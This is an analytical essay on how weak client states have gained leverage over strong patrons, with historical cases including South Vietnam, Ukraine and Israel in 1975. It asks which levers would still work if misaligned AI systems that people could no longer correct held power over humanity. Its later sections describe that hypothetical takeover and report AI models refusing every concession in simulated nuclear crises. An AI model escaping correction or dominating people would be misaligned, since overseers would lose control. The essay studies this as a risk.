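# Which Kinds of Weak-State Leverage Would Still Work on an AI Patron

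## Patrons, clients and leverage

Many small states have been clients of a much stronger state, their patron, and depended on it for weapons, money or a promise of protection. Clients have often won more than their patrons meant to give, a pattern that Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, described in a 1971 article, "The Big Influence of Small Allies". This is puzzling because the client has more to lose from a break, so one would expect the patron to set the terms.

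Keohane traced much of small allies' influence to the way the US government worked. As Long (2017) summarises the argument in *Small states, great power?*, Washington made foreign policy openly and through many competing offices, so an ally's leaders could appeal to American missionary zeal or court the narrow interests of a single office. Portugal, for example, used its influence over branches of the US military to get resources and pursue wider aims. Small allies also benefited from American fears that countries would fall to communism one after another. Spindel (2023), in *Arms for influence?*, cites Keohane's advice that a client should play the loyal ally, because a loyal ally can complain and ask for more without endangering the alliance. Half a century after Keohane, James's *Influencing the United States* described this influence from the allies' side and grouped their tactics into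 bargaining, lobbying and bonding.

Nearly all the leverage Keohane describes depended on what sort of patron the United States was. Small allies would have had much less of it over a patron with a single decision-maker and no fear that losing one ally would mean losing others. Other clients have controlled something that any patron in the same position would have had to bargain for, such as a road to a war zone. This difference matters for which kinds of leverage people would still have if AI systems with goals of their own became the stronger party.

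### Leverage and its doubters

Scholars of foreign policy usually treat the patron-client relationship as a negotiated answer to insecurity between unequal states, according to E-IR, a website on international relations. Both sides want something from it, so both can have leverage, which is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose something by refusing. Power is broader than leverage. In the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, which Long uses, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do, whether by leverage, persuasion or trickery.

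Some scholars doubt that clients have much leverage. *Promises under Pressure* (Blankenship 2018) cites several, including Kenneth Waltz, who argued that weak allies matter comparatively little to a great power because their allegiance is unlikely to decide a war. The historical record makes this hard to accept in full. Dwight Eisenhower thought the American troop presence in Europe would have failed if the troops had not gone home within ten years, but the allies resisted a withdrawal and the troops stayed.

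A better reason for caution is that patrons sometimes give up their own leverage. The political scientist Walter Ladwig studied American support for governments that were fighting insurgencies. According to a 2018 NDU Press review of his book, these clients almost always complied when the United States made aid conditional on reforms, but never did when it gave aid unconditionally with strong statements of support. Some clients may therefore look powerful only because their patrons don't attach conditions to aid.

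Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) gives two general explanations for the influence of weak states. One is that the strong state lacks skill or will. The other, which Baldwin preferred, is that power useful for one purpose may be useless for another, so the strong state "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". For example, bombers that deter a nuclear attack do little to make an ally reform its army. In Baldwin's view, the analyst has to ask who is trying to get whom to do what, and a list of each side's assets is not enough.

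### What each side has without a deal

Each side's leverage depends on what it would have without a deal, which is called its disagreement payoff or outside option. Suppose that a patron and a client can produce something worth 100 if they cooperate, and must agree on how to divide it. Without a deal, the patron would have 60 and the client 10, for a total of 70, so a deal creates a gain of 30. If they divide the gain evenly, each gets 15 more than its outside option, and the patron ends up with 75 and the client with 25.

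If the patron now has only 20 without a deal, the gain from a deal is 70. Each side adds 35 to what it would have alone, so the patron gets 55 and the client 45. The client is no richer or better armed and would still have only 10 on its own. It does better because the patron now loses more if there is no deal.

The patron's share equals 50 plus half the difference between its disagreement payoff and the client's. Each point cut from the patron's disagreement payoff therefore moves half a point to the client. The client can also raise its own disagreement payoff, for example by finding a second patron willing to bid. Against a patron with 60, raising it from 10 to 30 would increase the client's share from 25 to 35. If the two disagreement payoffs add up to more than 100, no bargain can satisfy both sides and the relationship ends.

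The even division is an assumption. Real bargains also depend on patience, bluff and whether anyone believes the threats, and formal models of bargaining between people and AI systems add such refinements. But the basic point holds up well in the history of alliances. Blankenship argues that a patron does more to reassure an ally when the ally can credibly threaten to leave and when its leaving would hurt the patron. East Germany got a reluctant Soviet Union to build the Berlin Wall by threatening to move closer to China.

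Clients also try to make it more damaging for the patron to leave. Michael Handel, who wrote on the external sources of weak states' strength, thought the simplest way for a weak state to commit a great power was to get a formal defence treaty or an unambiguous promise of support. A patron that has given either damages its reputation by leaving, so its disagreement payoff falls. This is also why Blankenship finds reassurance puzzling, since a patron that promises to stay gives up the threat to abandon its ally.

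The fall from 60 to 20 can have different causes. The client may control the only supply route to a war the patron is fighting. The president may believe that voters will punish him for losing the client, or he may be unable to bear writing off what his country has already spent there. Each cause has the same effect on the current negotiation, but a new president may not share the last two concerns, while the supply route would matter to him as long as the war continued.

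### Eight sources of leverage

A patron-dependent mechanism is a source of leverage that works only because of how the patron's decision-makers think, feel or stay in office. A structural mechanism would work on any patron with the same needs, options and rivals. The table provisionally sorts eight mechanisms into these two types, and at least three of the rows are debatable.

| Mechanism | Why refusing the client is costly | Provisional kind |
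|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Leaders hate to write off past spending that they cannot recover, and may put still more into a failing course (escalation of commitment) | Patron-dependent |
| Face | Leaders do not want others to see them as humiliated, weak or unreliable | Patron-dependent |
| Fear of blame | Leaders expect punishment for a loss that happens on their watch | Patron-dependent |
| Domestic politics | Voters, legislators or lobbies in the patron's own country back the client | Patron-dependent |
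| Limited attention | Officials are too busy to watch the client closely or work out an alternative to it | Patron-dependent |
| Local knowledge | The client knows people, places and languages that the patron does not | Structural |
| Chokepoints | The client controls something that the patron needs and cannot readily get elsewhere | Structural |
| Rivalry | Another patron would take the client on | Structural |

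Limited attention is hard to classify. Long points out that a matter of intense interest to a small state may be peripheral to a great power with worldwide concerns, and that the small state's greater interest and expertise partly make up for its weakness. Any patron with many clients and a fixed number of officials would have this problem, whatever the officials were like. Whether it counts as patron-dependent depends on how easily the patron can get more attention.

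Local knowledge gives a client structural leverage only while the patron cannot learn what the client knows, so a patron that learns quickly could end that leverage.

Face is the hardest to place because a leader may simply dislike looking weak, but a patron with many clients may also have a practical reason to look reliable, since the others will judge their own prospects by how it treats one of them. Spindel's study centers on this second motive. She uses the term "loyalty coercion" for a client's public or private complaint that its patron is mistreating a faithful ally. The complaint can work only if the patron believes its commitments are connected and cares about some audience's opinion. Both conditions could hold for a patron that has no pride.

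### Two comparisons

Historical cases can help distinguish patron-dependent leverage from structural leverage. A client's leverage was probably patron-dependent if it disappeared when the patron's leaders changed but the situation stayed the same. It was probably structural if it rose or fell with the situation while the patron stayed much the same.

In the summer of 2020, President Donald Trump announced that he would withdraw US troops from Germany. German politicians protested that Germany was a steadfast ally and that the decision was unacceptable. In 2021, Joe Biden, who cared much more about America's reputation with its allies, paused the withdrawal. Spindel sees no immediate security problem that the withdrawal would have caused. Germany could offer or withhold much the same things under both presidents, so the effect of its protest seems to have depended on who was president.

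Taiwan's experience in the 1970s points the other way. Washington wanted relations with mainland China, and selling arms to Taiwan complicated the effort. Taiwan's leaders kept stressing their record as a loyal ally, including their support for the American war in Vietnam. Henry Kissinger, secretary of state for part of the period, said bluntly that the United States did not need Taiwan, and that the problem was the effect of a sudden reversal on other friendly countries. The United States kept selling Taiwan arms under Richard Nixon, Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter, and sales rose from $139.4 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980. Taiwan's leverage outlasted two changes of president, so it seems to have come less from one man's vanity than from the United States having many allies. The evidence is far from decisive, though, because Kissinger served both Nixon and Ford, and American officials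 of that generation shared many of the beliefs behind the domino theory.

Central Asia is a useful case for comparing situations. Long notes that after 2001 its governments could play great powers off against each other for military and economic aid, because their territory had become strategically valuable. George W. Bush was president before and after the September 11 attacks, so a change of leader cannot explain the new American interest. But the attacks changed what he and his officials wanted, as well as what the territory was worth to them.

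Spindel's comparison of Taiwan with Pakistan is a looser version of the same test. The United States was the patron of both and wanted better relations with each client's main enemy. Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, complained of mistreatment much as Taiwan did, but he also kept threatening to turn to China. Pakistan asked for the F-104 fighter seven times between 1959 and 1961 before it got the aircraft, and from 1965 Washington pursued relations with India anyway. Spindel's explanation is that Pakistan's dealings with China ruined its claim to loyalty. If she is right, a client that plays on rivalry may lose the ability to use face as leverage. But Pakistan's main attempts came before the American defeat in Vietnam and Taiwan's came during and after it, so the patron's situation also differed somewhat.

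Neither comparison is ever perfectly clean. Leaders and situations tend to change together, often because voters replace a government when a war is going badly. Blankenship adds that an ally may want other options because of how the patron has treated it, and that both sides see threats coming and adjust before anyone makes them. The strongest leverage may therefore leave no visible quarrel. Schoppa (1999) looked only at economic negotiations between the United States and Japan to hold other influences constant, but claimed to have done so only for some of them. Long notes that crediting a client with an outcome requires saying what the patron would have done without the client's efforts, which nobody can observe.

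### What an AI patron would be

An AI patron would be one or more AI systems that pursue their own goals and hold more power than the people who deal with them. No such patron exists today. Companies own current AI systems, pay for the computers that run them, and can retrain or withdraw them. A customer who talks a shop's AI agent into a discount gets it from the shop, whose managers can change the agent's instructions. This would change if some AI systems were misaligned, meaning that their goals differed from those their developers or users intended, and people could no longer correct them. People would then be in roughly the position of a client, with things the stronger party might want but no way to compel it.

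The analogy with states is limited partly because states cannot copy themselves. A foreign ministry has a fixed number of people who know a given country. An AI system that could run more copies of itself might assign one to every client, which would weaken the leverage clients get from a patron's limited attention and perhaps from their own local knowledge. Copying also complicates leverage based on rivalry between patrons, because ten copies with the same goals would not necessarily bid against each other as ten governments would.

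Small states also have protections that an AI patron might not respect. Handel thought that alliance with a great power had become considerably less dangerous for weak states after the colonial era, as democratic and egalitarian norms spread. Long likewise credits norms, institutions and American policy with protecting small states' survival. Clients in the historical cases had those protections when they bargained, and a client is much better off without a deal when its patron will not just seize what it wants.

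Another difference could work in people's favour. Developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, so the systems may pick up human habits, possibly including a reluctance to abandon a failing project or a wish to look consistent. A mechanism that depends on the patron's psychology could then still work on an AI patron. Researchers can put the same AI system through the same negotiation hundreds of times, or change only the system. This allows a much cleaner comparison of leaders than history does, although a system that negotiates over a small sum under a company's control may behave differently from one that nobody controls.

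## South Vietnam, 1964–1975: sunk costs, face and fear of blame

South Vietnam was the anti-communist half of a country that the Geneva Accords had divided in 1954. By the early 1960s its government in Saigon was losing a war against the Viet Cong, communist insurgents whom North Vietnam supplied and directed. The United States paid for much of Saigon's war effort and sent advisers and, from March 1965, combat troops. Few clients have depended so heavily on a patron, yet Saigon ignored much of what Washington asked, and the aid continued for a decade.

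The American side is unusually easy to follow because President Lyndon Johnson taped his telephone calls, and in 1971 a former Defense Department official leaked the Pentagon Papers, the department's secret history of the war.

### How Saigon called Washington's bluff

According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 9a*, which covers December 1963 to June 1965, Saigon accepted each increase in aid without improving its performance. General Nguyen Khanh, who took power in a coup in January 1964, promised to mobilise the country but did little. When American officials offered a firmer commitment, including possible bombing of North Vietnam, Khanh's government pressed them to start bombing sooner. The Americans then tried to make committing their own forces conditional on reform. But Maxwell Taylor, the ambassador, advised acting against the North even if Saigon did not reform, so Saigon stood to get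 what it wanted either way. The generals seem to have realised this, and they defied him.

In one quarrel in the winter of 1964–65, though, Taylor held up Saigon's defence budget. The generals agreed to a compromise but went back on it once he released the money. This fits Ladwig's finding that such clients complied when aid came with conditions but not otherwise.

After American troops arrived in force, Washington asked less of Saigon. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 9b*, on the period up to late 1967, describes an envoy who threatened to cut dollar aid because Saigon was building up dollar reserves. Nobody in Washington or the embassy proposed holding back a payment, and Saigon answered with more promises. American civilians did stop supplies to single provinces, for four days in Kontum in 1966 and for eleven weeks in Bien Hoa in 1967, to make local chiefs account for the supplies. The American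 military command almost never did the same to Saigon's armed forces, and the one recorded case involved two fishing boats.

Saigon met some American demands. It wrote a constitution, held elections and moved half its army into pacification, the effort to secure and govern the countryside. It complied more readily with demands for decrees and ceremonies than with demands to remove corrupt officials.

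Some of Saigon's leverage was structural. Washington wanted a non-communist South Vietnam, had no other government to work with, and would have damaged its own war effort by cutting off Saigon's army. The Foreign Service Journal (2016) recounts that Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme from 1967, would not suspend aid when Saigon failed to act on evidence of corruption, because that meant weakening support for an ally in a war zone. Any patron would have faced this problem, but only while it wanted to win, and it is not obvious why Washington wanted to win so badly.

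### What Johnson and his officials feared

Washington might have stayed because it had already spent so much, because other countries would trust it less if it left, or because voters and Congress would punish whoever ordered the withdrawal. These motives usually lead to the same policy, so the public record does little to distinguish them, and private documents are more useful.

On 27 May 1964 Johnson telephoned Richard Russell, an old friend who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. In the Presidential Recordings Program's transcript, *Lyndon Johnson and Richard Russell on 27 May 1964*, Johnson asks how important Vietnam is to the United States. "It isn't important a damn bit," Russell answers. Johnson then brings up the treaty that set up the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, a regional defence pact. He says that if the United States ignored it, other countries would assume that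 it took none of its treaties seriously. Russell replies that the other members were just as bound by the treaty and were doing nothing. South Vietnam had not signed it, since the Geneva Accords barred the country from alliances, so Johnson's worry was mainly about what everyone else would conclude.

Johnson also feared blame at home. He said the Republicans would make an issue of Vietnam, and an election was less than six months away. He did not want to recall his ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, because Lodge would come home and campaign against him. He thought a president might even be impeached for withdrawing, and asked Russell, "they'd impeach a President, though, that'd run out, wouldn't they?" Russell did not think so. Johnson mostly feared other politicians, because he thought ordinary Americans knew little about Vietnam and cared less. But he also expected trouble if he sent troops,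 since the deaths of 35 Americans that year had already caused an outcry.

Past spending hardly came up in the call. Russell mentioned the money only to complain that the United States kept pouring it in without even getting goodwill in return. He called the original decision to go in "water over the dam". The closest thing to a sunk-cost motive was his view that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, felt it was up to him personally to see the thing through. Russell suggested sending out people new to the problem, such as the retired general Omar Bradley, because they would have fewer fixed ideas.

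This was one conversation with a friend, and Johnson may have exaggerated his doubts to hear what Russell would say. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, had less reason to perform when he drafted *Proposed Course of Action re: Vietnam* (1965) for McNamara on 24 March of that year. He gave American aims percentages:

| Aim | Weight |
|---|---|
| Avoid a humiliating defeat, for the sake of the American "reputation as a guarantor" | 70% |
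| Keep South Vietnam and the territory next to it out of Chinese hands | 20% |
| Let the South Vietnamese enjoy a better, freer way of life | 10% |

McNaughton added that the aim was not to "help a friend", although it would be hard to stay if Saigon asked the Americans to go. The percentages are one official's rough judgement in a first draft, and he did not explain how he reached them. He was blunter than his colleagues, but they held similar views. "Humiliation", or a phrase meaning the same thing, appears in countless memoranda from the spring and summer of 1965, according to the commentary in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*.

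George Ball, an undersecretary of state who wanted a compromise, warned in *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam* (1 July 1965) that large casualties would start "a well-nigh irreversible process", because the United States could then no longer stop short of its full objectives without national humiliation. On this account, sunk costs matter because they make leaving look worse to other people, so even a president who felt nothing about the money or the dead would find it harder to leave after 10,000 deaths than after 35.

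### The case for guarding a reputation

Johnson and McNaughton may have been right to worry about reputation. The United States had promised to defend dozens of countries, which would judge its reliability partly by how it treated Saigon. If they began to doubt it, some might make terms with the Soviet Union or China, or build nuclear weapons. McNaughton's wording supports this reading, because he worried about the country's reputation as a guarantor, which is an asset. He thought the United States had to come out looking like a "good doctor" that had kept its promises and taken risks, even if South Vietnam fell.

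The argument depends on how much abandoning Saigon would have damaged the United States' other alliances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that South Vietnam was worth 1 to the United States in itself and all its other alliances together were worth 100. If abandoning Saigon would have cut the value of the others by 5 percent, it made sense to accept losses of up to 6 to prevent that. If the cut would have been half a percent, the limit was 1.5. Officials had no way to measure the percentage. Ball thought they had greatly exaggerated it and that fighting on would probably end in humiliation anyway, after terrible losses.

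Later events mostly support Ball. After Saigon fell in April 1975, Japan and the NATO countries kept their American alliances. There was some regional damage, as Thailand asked American forces to leave and SEATO dissolved in 1977. Officials who had overestimated the damage were still right that the United States had a real interest at stake. McNaughton's draft lists ways to limit the harm, such as publicising how unusual South Vietnam's weaknesses were, or using Saigon's next coup or anti-American "tantrum" as an occasion to leave. A client that relies on its patron's concern for reputation loses leverage once the patron finds a respectable way to leave.

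### A new president, then a reluctant Congress

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969. He had not sent the troops and belonged to the other party, so he could have left quickly and blamed Johnson. But he took four years to bring the troops home, kept funding Saigon, and privately promised its president, Nguyen Van Thieu, to respond "with full force" if North Vietnam broke the peace agreement of January 1973. Responsibility for the original decision therefore can't have been the main reason the United States stayed in Vietnam. Nixon worried about reputation much as Johnson had, and he also had reason to fear blame for a defeat during his own presidency.

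Saigon had already noticed that its position was weakening. By 1970 it faced budget shortfalls of up to 70 percent without American aid, according to *Saigon Goes Global*. In a planning memo quoted there, foreign ministry planners wrote that until March 1968 South Vietnam had only needed to explain that it was fighting communism. They now expected the Americans to leave, and the government looked for other allies. Air University's *Understanding the Failure of the US Security Transfer during the Vietnam War* points out that American officials had no operational control of Thieu's troops in the field but could threaten to withhold aid until he appointed better commanders.

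Congress stopped paying in full. For the fiscal year that began in July 1974, it authorised $1 billion in military aid and then appropriated $700 million, less than half what the administration had requested. Nixon resigned that August. In April 1975, as North Vietnamese forces closed in on Saigon, President Gerald Ford asked for another $722 million in military aid, which Congress did not provide. Saigon fell on 30 April. Congress had reduced the aid but not ended it, and War on the Rocks' *Facts About the Vietnam War, Part V* (2017) attributes the collapse as much to South Vietnam's own strategy and leadership as to the cuts.

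Different people made this decision, which suggests that Saigon's leverage had depended partly on who was in charge. Ford still wanted to pay. Most members of Congress had made no promise to Thieu, and none would bear the blame alone for losing Vietnam, as a president would. A client can lobby a legislature directly, as Israel did with great success in 1975, but Saigon had few supporters left in Congress.

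But the situation had changed too. The last American combat troops had left in March 1973 and the prisoners of war were home, so a defeat would no longer kill or strand American soldiers in large numbers. A 1973 law barred American forces from fighting in Indochina again. Nixon had visited China in 1972, which made McNaughton's 20 percent aim look less urgent. The peace agreement let Washington argue that it had kept its word. In the bargaining terms of the previous section, the patron's disagreement payoff was much higher in 1974 than in 1965, whoever was in office. We can't tell from this case how much of Saigon's loss came from the new decision-makers and how much from the new situation.

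### Ukraine in 2025

A more recent change of president gives a cleaner comparison. Joe Biden had promised to support Ukraine against Russia's invasion for as long as it took. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and quarrelled with President Volodymyr Zelensky on camera on 28 February. He paused military aid on 3 March, and by 5 March his administration had also paused intelligence sharing. It lifted both pauses on 11 March, after Ukraine agreed to a 30-day ceasefire on condition that Russia did the same.

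Trump treated past American spending as a debt. He said the United States had spent $350 billion and that he wanted the equivalent of $500 billion in Ukrainian minerals. The Kiel Institute, a German research institute that tracks the aid, counted about €114 billion, or roughly $120 billion, through 2024. Congress had appropriated more, about $175 billion, but part of that paid for American forces in Europe and for restocking American arsenals. The minerals agreement signed on 30 April 2025 did not make Ukraine repay past aid, but it allowed the United States to count new military aid as a contribution to a joint investment fund.

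The same spending was an argument for carrying on under one president, since stopping would waste it, and an argument for demanding repayment under the other. A client that reminds its patron how much the patron has already invested can't be sure which conclusion it will draw.

Circumstances had also changed somewhat. The war was entering its fourth year, European governments together were now giving more than the United States, and House Republicans had already held up a large aid package for months before it passed in April 2024. But between January and March 2025 American policy changed a great deal while the front line moved little, so Ukraine's leverage seems to have depended on the patron. Ukraine still kept some leverage, because the pause lasted only eight days, but it had to accept the ceasefire proposal to end it.

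### Staw's experiment and its replications

The best-known attempt to isolate the effect of past decisions in the laboratory is by Barry Staw, an organisational psychologist. In 1976 he had 240 business students play a company's financial executive. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million of research money, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. Five simulated years later, all of them split another $20 million between the same divisions. Staw also varied whether the chosen division had done well or badly in the meantime.

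Students who had made the first choice and seen it fail gave the failing division about $13 million of the $20 million, while students who had inherited the same failure gave it about $9 million. The company had lost the same $10 million in both cases, so the difference came from having made the decision. This suggests that people keep paying to avoid admitting a mistake, to themselves or to others. Russell's remark about McNamara describes much the same thing.

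The finding has not held up very well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the Economics and Business Review (2021), gave Staw's scenario to Polish participants and analysed 365 of them, about one and a half times Staw's sample. They found no escalation, and participants gave more to the more promising division. Staw had asked the students responsible for the first choice to write a short justification of it. The 2021 study left out this step, which may have affected the result. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists this failure and one mixed result. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

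Researchers also disagree about whether sunk-cost behaviour requires someone to impress. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for one that was better in every way. Twenty-three percent kept the worse ticket, and only about a third of this effect came from people overvaluing things simply because they own them. Participants had no failing project to defend to a boss, so some people apparently honour past effort for its own sake. The Polish replication also cites an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical stories and the reverse when they made actual choices. This matters for AI systems because nearly all the tests on them use hypothetical stories.

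### The same experiment with an AI model

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran each of the four versions of Staw's scenario 500 times on o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. To make the model responsible, they had it choose which division got the first $10 million, then told it that senior managers were watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgement. The table shows how much of the $20 million went, on average, to the division that had received the first investment.

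| Situation | Staw's students | o4-mini, in Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Made the first choice, and it failed | about $13 million | $4.65 million |
| Inherited the first choice, and it failed | about $9 million | $5.18 million |
| Made the first choice, and it succeeded | about $9 million | $14.41 million |
| Inherited the first choice, and it succeeded | about $8 million | $14.19 million |

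The model moved money towards whichever division was doing better. It gave slightly less money to a failing division when it was responsible for the failure, the opposite of what Staw found. The warning about its job did not make it defend its earlier choice either. In a second study, the model advised an executive who wanted to put more money into a failing division, and it supported the plan in none of 500 runs. The rest of that study is hard to interpret because the model usually backed moving money away from a recovering division and usually opposed moving it away from a worsening one, which a sensible adviser would not do.

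Barkett and colleagues also found what they call escalation in two other set-ups. In one, pairs of models exchanged three rounds of messages and then divided the money after a failure. They escalated in 99.2 percent of 251 runs when the two were equals, and in 46.2 percent of 249 runs when one was an executive and the other an adviser. If the gap is real, it suggests that AI systems can talk each other into putting more money into something that has failed, and that equals do so more than a boss and a subordinate.

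However, the paper never defines escalation for this study, and at least one column of its figures is probably wrong. In each group, the average share of money going to one division is identical to the escalation rate, at 46.2 and 99.2 percent. Two groups of nearly equal size with those averages can't produce the reported overall average of 48.7 percent.

In the other set-up, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. It gave that division an average of 68.95 percent of a $50 million budget. But the character also held stock options tied to the division, feared for his job, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. The options gave him a selfish reason to prop up the division even if he felt nothing about the past. Barkett and colleagues did not run a version without the options, so the result can't separate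 attachment from self-interest.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested more model families, but the models were older, dating from 2023 and 2024. It found that larger and more advanced models became more rational on questions about beliefs, such as forecasting, and more human-like on questions about preferences, such as how to treat gains and losses. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 did so on one. Many economists explain sunk-cost behaviour by people's dislike of accepting a loss, so the preference results give some reason to doubt that better models will always ignore past spending. Telling a model to act as a rational investor made its answers somewhat more rational, and an AI patron could presumably give itself the same instruction.

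### Models that would not concede

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested something closer to face. His *Shall we play a game?* (2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini models, each playing the leader of a nuclear power. The full study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), used seven scenarios and a ladder of thirty options that ran up to all-out nuclear war. Eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but a losing side escalated or fought on until it lost.

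The models also used their reputations strategically. In games without a deadline, Claude kept its word while the stakes were low, then did more than it had announced once its opponent expected restraint. GPT-5.2 was passive in open-ended games but turned suddenly aggressive when it faced a deadline.

The refusal to concede may come from the role, since playing a leader in a fictional nuclear crisis encourages toughness. It also wouldn't clearly help a client. A patron that is unwilling to back down might spend heavily to avoid losing a client to a rival, as Washington did, but it might equally refuse a client's open demands.

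### Which motives could work on an AI patron

People should not rely on sunk costs for leverage over an AI patron. Sunk costs barely figured in the American decisions of 1964 and 1965, and Trump treated past spending as a debt to be repaid. Acting alone, o4-mini cut its losses faster than Staw's students did, though it is now several generations old. The evidence that AI systems escalate their commitment in groups or under a strong persona is too weak to plan around.

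Fear of blame at home looks like an even weaker source of leverage over an AI patron. Johnson worried about an election, a hostile party and impeachment, and an AI that nobody could vote out or dismiss would have none of these worries. The fear could survive in another form if the patron were several AI systems that could punish one another for failures. As long as companies control AI systems, the companies take the blame, and people have leverage over them for the ordinary reasons.

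Concern for reputation is the most likely to carry over, because an AI patron could have good reason to protect its reputation without feeling any pride. A patron that dealt with many separate groups of people, or with other AI systems, would want them to believe its promises, and breaking a promise to one could make the others harder to deal with. This requires that the others find out and have some choice about cooperating. If the patron dealt with humanity as a single client and no other AI system was watching, there would be no third party whose trust it could lose. Even with an audience, it could, like McNaughton, look for a way of leaving that the audience would excuse.

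## Israel and the US Congress, 1975: the patron's domestic politics

In the spring of 1975, while Congress was declining to pay for a last defence of Saigon, most senators were about to defend aid to Israel, another American client. Israel depended on the United States for advanced weapons and a great deal of money. It had held Egypt's Sinai peninsula since the 1967 war. After the October 1973 war, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger began negotiating a staged Israeli withdrawal. Israel and Egypt signed a first agreement in January 1974, and President Gerald Ford wanted a second.

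### Ford's reassessment

Talks between Israel and Egypt failed in March 1975. According to the Center for Israel Education's *President Gerald Ford*, the two sides disagreed about the Sinai oil fields, Israeli ships in the Suez Canal and Egypt's refusal to promise an end to belligerency. Ford blamed Israel, and on 21 March he told Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin that he had ordered an immediate reassessment of American policy in the region (*President Ford Letter to Prime Minister Rabin Threatening Reassessment of Policy*, 1975).

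A week later he told his National Security Council to keep the Israelis at arm's length. According to the White House's *Minutes National Security Council Meeting* (1975), he held up the visit of an Israeli team coming to assess the F-15 fighter. He also asked James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, to delay high-priority weapons if he could. Schlesinger objected that the United States had committed to deliver one of them, the Lance missile. Nelson Rockefeller, the vice president, said, "I thought they had a commitment, too, on negotiations." Schlesinger's deputy, William Clements, suggested prolonging the Lance training to delay delivery.

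The hold was only partial. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Ambassador Dinitz' Remarks to the Press Following Meeting with Secretary Kissinger* (1975) records Israel's ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, insisting in July that there had never been an embargo and that only talks about new orders had stopped. He had reason to play down the quarrel, and JTA's *Schlesinger Dinitz Confer for Two Hours* reports that Washington was holding back the Lance missile. Israel did not get a formal offer of F-15s until December.

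Ford's advisers also saw a military risk in pressing too hard. William Colby, the CIA director, thought Israel could probably beat Egypt and Syria together in seven to ten days. Clements and the treasury secretary, William Simon, feared that Israel might attack first if it doubted American support. That fear gave Israel some structural leverage, since any patron that wanted to avoid a war would have shared it.

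### Seventy-six senators

Ford, a former congressman, said at the same meeting that Israeli representatives "float very freely on Capitol Hill" and that he could do nothing about it. Rabin had been ambassador in Washington and knew Congress well. He turned to Congress for help, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Obama should take heed of the failing legacy of Mideast 'reassessment'*.

The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) records Ford telling Kissinger on 6 May that he did not intend to change his position. In another recorded conversation two days later, Kissinger told Ford that senators Jacob Javits and Henry Jackson were circulating a letter in support of Israel, and warned him to expect "monumental pressures". Kissinger thought Israel's supporters would try one White House assistant after another until they found someone who could get around him.

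In a 1975 letter, US senators asked President Ford to be responsive to Israel's "urgent military and economic needs" and called it dangerous to withhold military equipment (Jewish Virtual Library, *Congress & the Middle East*, 1975). The National Archives' *Letter from 75 Senators to President Gerald Ford in Support of Israel* (1975) gives the date as 21 May and the number of signatures as 75. The usual figure is 76, made up of 51 Democrats and 25 Republicans according to Time's *Israel's Senate Majority*.

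Seventy-six senators had signed the letter, ten more than the 66 needed to override a veto with one Senate seat vacant. But signing a letter is much easier than voting to overrule a president of one's own party, and an override also needs two-thirds of the House. Some signers went further. According to JTA's *White House Says Ford Will Consider Senators Letter*, Hubert Humphrey called the delay in Ford's foreign aid request a way of putting pressure on Israel and promised hearings in June whether or not the request had arrived.

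Ford told Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, that the letter's impact was "negligible", according to the Center for Israel Education's *May 22, 1975*. Ford had reason to play it down to Sadat, and the fuller record of their meetings in Salzburg in early June suggests the impact was greater. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Kissinger proposes getting a limited agreement first, then perhaps putting forward a plan for an overall settlement around December, but not carrying it out before 1977. He expected even the proposal to cause "an explosion in America", and he wanted to act in the honeymoon after Ford's hoped-for re-election.

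Ford said Congress could not force an aid figure on him because he could sustain a veto. But he needed Congress for other things. Kissinger warned Sadat that if the administration held back Israel's aid, Egypt's aid would become "hostage" to Israel's. Sadat suggested that Americans staff warning stations in Sinai, a plan Congress would have to approve. Ford liked the idea partly because Israel's supporters would help him win support for it if Israel accepted.

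### The September agreement

Egypt and Israel reached their second agreement on 1 September. Israel withdrew to the eastern side of the Sinai passes and gave up the Abu Rudeis oil field, as HistoryCentral's *Sinai II Agreement* describes. Egypt promised not to use force but did not formally end the state of war. Israel gave up much of what it had refused to give up in March, and Ford's pressure may have contributed.

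Israel also got a high price from Washington. In the Office of the Historian's *Memoranda of Agreement*, the United States undertakes to:

- make every effort to meet Israel's military and economic needs, within the limits of what Congress approved
- guarantee Israel a supply of oil for five years if it could not buy enough elsewhere
- vote against any Security Council resolution that it judged harmful to the agreement
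- refuse to recognise or negotiate with the Palestine Liberation Organization until the PLO recognised Israel's right to exist and accepted two UN resolutions.

The last promise delayed official American dealings with the PLO until 1988, according to the Center for Israel Education's *US Israel Memorandum of Understanding Dealing with Future Negotiations* (1975).

On 8 September, a week after the agreement, Kissinger and Ford discussed how much aid to request for Israel. According to the White House record, Kissinger said he had reminded a House committee that 76 senators wanted aid to reflect Israel's needs. Israel put those needs at $2.6 billion before the agreement and $3.2 billion after it. Kissinger suggested $2.3 billion if Israel's side would stop obstructing two other measures in Congress, a sale of Hawk missiles to Jordan and aid to Turkey. Ford agreed, "but only if they will really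 work for those two items", so he was willing to give Israel aid partly in return for its influence in Congress.

### The leader's costs and the state's

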